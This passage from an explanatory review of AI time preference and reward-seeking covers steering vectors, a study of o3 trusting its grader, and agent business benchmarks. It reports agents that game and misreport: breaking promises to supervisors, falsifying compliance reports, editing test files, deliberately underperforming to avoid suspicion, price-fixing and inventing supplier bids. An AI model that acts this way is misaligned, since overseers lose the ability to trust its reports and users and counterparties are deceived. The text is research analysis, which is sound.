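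By the end of the user's message, the model's activations for prompts with different deadlines are ordered by deadline, from seconds to centuries, but they don't yet predict which investment it will choose. Then, over the few formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, attention turns this ordered scale into a two-way split between the short-term and long-term options.

The model can represent deadlines in the right order and still choose an investment that misses them, possibly because the detail gets lost as it selects an option. Any model that replies with a single letter has to make its choice by the last tokens before the answer. Those tokens also mark the assistant's turn, and fine-tuning teaches a model to use them, but losing the detail there wouldn't show that fine-tuning was the cause.

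The model's default time preference is the hardest part to locate. When neither prompt contained a deadline, the MLPs contributed little, and the effect was concentrated in attention at layers 21 and 22. That result comes from only ten pairs of prompts, compared with 57 pairs with deadlines. The model appears to process a stated deadline, such as "you need the money within two years", partly differently from its default preference for waiting, so an experiment on one may not explain the other.

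The preference may be located at a similar depth in other sizes of Qwen3. In nine versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, patching attention had its largest effect about 60 to 70% of the way through the layers. But patching the best attention layer restored roughly 90% of the difference between the two runs in the smallest models, and only 18 to 30% in those with at least 4 billion parameters. The figures for the smallest models are unstable because some of those models barely distinguished the two prompts. Still, in larger models the preference probably depends on many components.

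### Steering towards the long term

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations while it runs. The list, or vector, points from typical activations for one kind of text towards those for another. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the direction that their probe at layer 26 used to separate short-term from long-term text, and added it at other layers:

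h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the vector and α is the strength of the push. A positive α pushes towards the long term and a negative α towards the short term. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal as soon as the researchers stop adding the vector.

The score was the average log-probability of long-term completions minus that of short-term ones. It rose from 0.17 without steering to 1.39 with the vector added at layer 22 and α = 50. This increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term completion over the short-term one by exp(1.22), or about 3.4. If the two completions were the only possible replies, the chance of the long-term one would rise from 54% to 80%.

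The score rose steadily as α increased, as it should if the vector captures a real direction for long-term thinking. At α = 20, adding the vector at layer 22 raised the score to 0.68, but adding it at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate, raised it only to 0.40. The model may already have computed much of its choice by layer 26.

Steering also affected longer replies. The researchers prompted the model for advice on 13 neutral subjects, such as how a team should handle a major organizational challenge. Without steering, the advice was to communicate clearly and engage employees. Steering towards the long term shifted the emphasis to resilience and shared purpose. Steering towards the short term produced advice to communicate immediately and a question about the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the replies from −10 for extremely short-term to +10 for extremely long-term. With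 the vector at layer 22 and a strength of 50, the average rating rose by 2.2 with long-term steering and fell by 4.0 with short-term steering. At a strength of 60, the output became incoherent.

Some of this shift may be a change in vocabulary. Claude's rating instructions included looking for time-related keywords, and nobody checked its ratings against human ones. Advice can use words like "resilient" and "future-ready" without reflecting a greater willingness to wait for rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the vector on short-term and long-term completions and on open-ended advice, but not on the 27 choices about money. Measuring its effect on k would show much more clearly whether the vector changes how the model values a delay or mainly changes its wording.

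Even a large effect on k would not show where the preference came from. The researchers extracted the vector from a finished model, and it would work equally well whether the direction first appeared in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

### Selecting a character or creating one

In one version of Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, the network has no goals of its own and only predicts what the assistant character would probably do. If asked to choose between $100 now and $120 in a year, it would predict which one that character would choose.

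That could explain why recent models seem so much more patient than the human controls. The helpful assistant is knowledgeable, level-headed and has no pressing need for money, so a network predicting such a character should often predict that it will wait. A KL penalty is also a reason to expect the assistant to inherit preferences from the reference model. But fitting the results after the fact is weak support for this explanation, because if the models had been impatient, one could as easily have pointed to all the impatient people in the training text.

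The persona account also complicates any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. A base model has no fixed persona, so it should predict a gambler's choice after a gambler's diary and an adviser's choice after a pension leaflet. Its time preference is therefore a range. Suppose k runs from 0.001 to 0.05 across a varied set of characters, and the fine-tuned assistant has a k of 0.0016. Fine-tuning could have selected a patient character from that range. A k of 0.0001 would be harder to explain by selection alone, because it lies below the range.

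Experiments on other traits support the claim that much of what fine-tuning draws on exists before fine-tuning begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts vectors for character traits from copies of a model saved at successive points in pretraining, then uses them to steer the final base model and its fine-tuned versions. Vectors from early in pretraining still worked on the fully trained assistant. *Whether, Not Which*, a 2026 paper on emotion in language models, reports that probes detected emotion equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, and that later training rearranged the representations of emotion but did not create them.

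These results are good evidence against the view that fine-tuning builds an assistant's character from nothing, but much weaker evidence about the default level of a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes post-training as adjusting the strength of traits that pretraining has already established. Most of the suppression occurred during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For a trait such as patience, a questionnaire measures that strength. Pretraining could supply the whole range from impulsive to patient, and post-training could still determine where in that range the assistant falls.

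The same method would work for time preference. If a vector for long-term preference from an early checkpoint of a base model also steered the finished assistant, the direction must have existed before fine-tuning. Scoring the unsteered model at every later stage would then show when its default preference changed. A jump after DPO would suggest that the preferred responses caused the change, while a gradual rise during pretraining would suggest that the training text did.

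Another approach, which takes more resources, is to change which characters appear in the pretraining text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserts short first-person reflections into ordinary documents, written by another model that follows a list of values. A marker before each reflection shows that the assistant's persona is commenting. The network learns to predict both the document and the reflection, and post-training later attaches the assistant to this persona. The goal is to give the assistant clear and controllable values, and the paper is not about patience.

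The technique could still separate the effects of the two stages. Researchers could pretrain one copy of a small model on reflections that favour waiting for larger rewards, and another on reflections that favour taking what is available now. Both copies would then go through the same post-training, which would include no questions about money. If their discount rates still differed afterwards, the persona from pretraining would be enough to cause a difference in time preference. If the rates converged, post-training would have overridden the persona's effect, even though no grader had scored a choice between earlier and later rewards.

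## Frontier models observed in training and in use

The experiments on personas and steering mostly used small open models, which outsiders can retrain and inspect. The largest commercial models do more realistic work, often for hours at a time, but their developers keep most training settings private, so differences between finished models are hard to explain. Comparing copies of one model saved during a single training run avoids part of this problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, have done this with OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

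### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

A model that aims to please its grader behaves like one that aims to please its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers, written as though the grader rewarded a particular behavior. They chose this over the simpler method of stating it in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

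The documents also described a second authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, as having the opposite preference. In early trials without this conflict, models tended to infer that all the authorities wanted the same things, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to serve its users. The researchers then trained another copy with the two preferences swapped and compared how the copies behaved.

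In one test, the model had a programming task it could finish only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

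| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The 87% rate was also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so by default the model already behaved much like one that expects a reward for finishing. A second task, in which the model could falsify a compliance report, showed the same pattern.

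Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints on coding habits that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tasks, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws. Their choices changed much less when those other authorities conflicted with one another, which is good evidence that the model had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and in the promise task, but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises. The researchers checked whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the shift.

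All four checkpoints come from the same pretrained network, so pretraining alone can't explain the rise. The reinforcement learning probably caused it, though the study doesn't show whether the rewards, the kinds of task or the length of the episodes mattered most. Results from two open models that Redwood Research trained point to the rewards. Their training rewarded any code that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. For one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

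The o3 results come from one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently.

### How far ahead a reward-seeker looks

Højmark and colleagues use the term terminal reward-seeking for a model that wants the current score for its own sake. Such a model's goal horizon ends with the episode, even if it breaks promises to get the score. In instrumental reward-seeking, the model wants the grader's approval in order to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. The model's goal horizon could then be years long, as with Carlsmith's schemer.

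Both kinds of model would break the promise when they believed the grader rewarded finishing, so the study's method cannot distinguish them. The difference grew from 16 points to 78, which shows that the model's behavior came to depend more on the grader. It does not show that the model looked further ahead, because a model could become much more responsive to scores while still giving no weight to anything after the current score.

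Researchers could try to distinguish a model whose goal is the score itself from one whose goal is later influence by keeping the grader's preferences the same and changing what the model believes happens after scoring. If it believed that nobody would ever use the score, the first model would still pursue it, while the second would have less reason to. A null result would be hard to interpret, because a model might also misread the situation or follow the grader out of habit.

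According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, as recounted by Højmark and colleagues, a model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This suggests that the model took into account what would happen after it was scored. It is only weak evidence of a goal that extends beyond the episode, however, because the check could have been part of the same evaluation. Højmark and colleagues also refer to published evidence of a model acting to preserve its values beyond the current exchange.

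The o3 tests were mostly short, simple programming tasks. These give a model few chances to accept a lower score now for a better result later, so they probably would not reveal a long goal horizon even if o3 had one.

### Stopping work when the context window seems full

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. An agent that works for hours fills this window with code, tool output and its own reasoning. In September 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to track how much space it had left. Cognition also reported that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room. Developers call this "context anxiety".

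Cognition found that an instruction at the start of the prompt did not prevent the behavior, so its engineers had to repeat the instruction at the end. They got better results by turning on a context window of one million tokens but letting the agent use only 200,000. The model then worked normally, apparently because it estimated that it had far more space than it would use.

Cognition gives no counts, but its report suggests that Sonnet 4.5's behavior depends on the model's estimate of how much space is left in its context window. If the model had simply learned to stop after a certain number of tokens, enlarging the window shouldn't have helped, because the agent still used at most 200,000.

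Finishing early can be sensible for an agent with little space. Suppose it can submit a quick repair that works 60% of the time, or use another 30,000 tokens on a careful one that works 90% of the time. If it runs out of space first, it submits nothing and fails. With a probability q of running out, the careful repair succeeds

0.9(1 − q)

of the time, so the quick one is better whenever q is above one third. An agent with 150,000 tokens left should take the careful route. If it wrongly believes that it has only 20,000 left, the same reasoning leads it to rush. Cognition reports that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, while giving very precise figures. Some of its haste could therefore be good budgeting based on a bad estimate.

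Other observations fit a learned habit better. Developers often use compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to free up space. A model that was only budgeting its space should slow down again afterwards. In an engineering post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reported that compaction was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. The engineers had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with written notes on the work so far. But the post describes practical experience rather than a controlled comparison, and the model may have inferred from the summary that it had been running out of room.

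Training could teach a model to budget, so budgeting and a learned limit are not strict alternatives. Giving a score of zero to any run that overflows the context window could teach budgeting even at γ = 1, much as a zero for exceeding the turn limit did for the agents of Zhu and colleagues. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training, though Cognition suspects that the model learned to anticipate how many tokens its tool calls would use. The model ran many calls in parallel when the window was fairly empty and became more cautious as it filled.

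To distinguish sensible budgeting from a crude rule, researchers could give an agent jobs of different sizes, show it a false count of remaining tokens, and record when it begins to wrap up. An agent that budgets well would begin earlier when the remaining work needed more tokens, while one following a crude rule would begin at the same displayed count whatever the job.

Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behavior. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone with the same software and that the resets had become useless. Anthropic has not explained the difference between the models. If it trained both without a discount, as in nearly all published recipes, γ can't be the cause.

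Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more notes for itself as its context window filled, sometimes using more tokens on summaries than on the problem. These notes can help a later session continue the same task, so the model was in a sense working towards something beyond its current window. The later session may still be part of the same episode, because a context window only limits memory and one episode may use several windows in turn.

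Agents can also stop early because they overrate their work. Agents that Anthropic asked to judge their own work tended to praise it even when it was obviously mediocre. An agent that mistakes a broken program for a finished one will stop even if it is patient.

A finished model's length preference depends partly on how people deploy it, including the software around it. An engineer at Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, first as a single agent and then, with the same weights, as a team with separate planning, building and checking roles. The team expanded the one-sentence request into a plan with 16 features, and its run cost more than 20 times as much. The team's game could be played, but the single agent's did not respond to input.

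### A simulated year in the vending business

Some tests give an agent a task that runs for months of simulated time. In Vending-Bench 2, created by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It buys stock, sets prices and deals with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

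According to a slide from a talk by Andon Labs' co-founder, recorded by AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks listed. The 2,000 turns are 40 times the longest limit in the training recipe of Ren and colleagues. Models can evidently keep working far beyond the episode lengths in that recipe, but frontier models may have been trained on much longer episodes.

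Claude Opus 5 had the best result reported by the end of July 2026. It started each run with $500 and finished with an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, though this figure doesn't come from people playing the game. Opus 5's average was about 18% of that estimate.

A higher balance does not necessarily mean better foresight. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but behaved better. Its predecessors had used deception to increase their balance, while Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price-fixing schemes. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from honesty rather than poor planning. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model, Claude Fable 5, a step back in conduct towards the earlier ones.

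A competitive version lets several models trade and email each other. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5's $11,182 comes from the single-player test, although two trade publications attribute it to this version. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

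A seller that breaks a price agreement early may value today's sales too highly, or it may expect its rival to cheat first or to forgive it. Suppose two sellers each earn $20 a day while they keep to a minimum price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $35 that day, and both earn $10 a day afterward. With 100 days left, a seller earns $2,000 by keeping the agreement and only $1,025 by breaking it. With two days left, it earns $40 by keeping the agreement and $45 by breaking it. GPT-5.6 Sol cut its price early but won its round, so the cut is not clear evidence of short-sightedness.

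Ignoring refunds is equally hard to interpret. Only the final balance counts, so a refund helps the agent only if it brings in more money before the year ends. An agent that plans for the whole year could ignore complaints because it expects no such benefit, while an impatient one could ignore them to keep the cash today.

The prompt also supplies the year-long goal, so careful planning for December doesn't show that an agent would choose a distant outcome by itself.

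### Early costs and later gains

A vending business requires some patience, because the owner pays for stock before selling it, but most of that money comes back quickly. *CEO-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier simulations such as Vending-Bench do not test whether agents can plan around delayed consequences. In CEO-Bench, agents run a software start-up for 500 simulated days, using 34 tools and a business database. Research takes days or weeks to produce results, and a mistake may show up only later, when customers leave. Cutting research would make a manager look successful at first but hurt the business later, so CEO-Bench is a much better setting than Vending-Bench for studying patience.

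Start-up simulations have already shown large differences between models. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models manage employees and choose contracts over a simulated year. Payroll kept growing and some clients were hostile, so early mistakes did more damage over time. Each model played three times, starting with $200,000, and only three models consistently finished with more than that. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million, just ahead of GLM-5 at $1.21 million. One common failure was taking on too much work in parallel. A model that accepts five contracts with staff for two may miss all five deadlines, but it is more likely to have misjudged its capacity than to dislike waiting.

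The clearest example of agents passing up later gains comes from *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game in which players trade resources and bid for productive assets. A good player invests early, lets production grow and turns it into points near the end. In a typical failed game, the agent made valid moves that looked reasonable at the time, but it bought too few productive assets early and so had little to convert into points at the end.

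This could be impatience, but the agent would have to be very impatient. Suppose an asset costs 10 points and produces 2 points on each later turn of a 12-turn game. An agent that buys it on the first turn gets back 22 points. With a discount factor of γ per turn, the purchase is worthwhile if

2(γ + γ² + … + γ¹¹) > 10

This holds for any γ above about 0.86, so an agent that understood the returns would refuse only if it discounted by more than about 14% per turn. An agent with no discount would also refuse if it judged each move by its immediate effect without working out the total. *SidConArena* favours the second explanation, describing the problem as a failure to connect individual decisions into an investment plan.

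Researchers could test this by telling the agent the asset's total return before each purchase. If it then invested early, its earlier reluctance would have come from poor calculation. If it still refused, even though it knew that only the final score counted, impatience would be a more plausible explanation. Repeating the test on checkpoints from one training run would show whether reinforcement learning had changed the agent's willingness to wait or only its ability to calculate.
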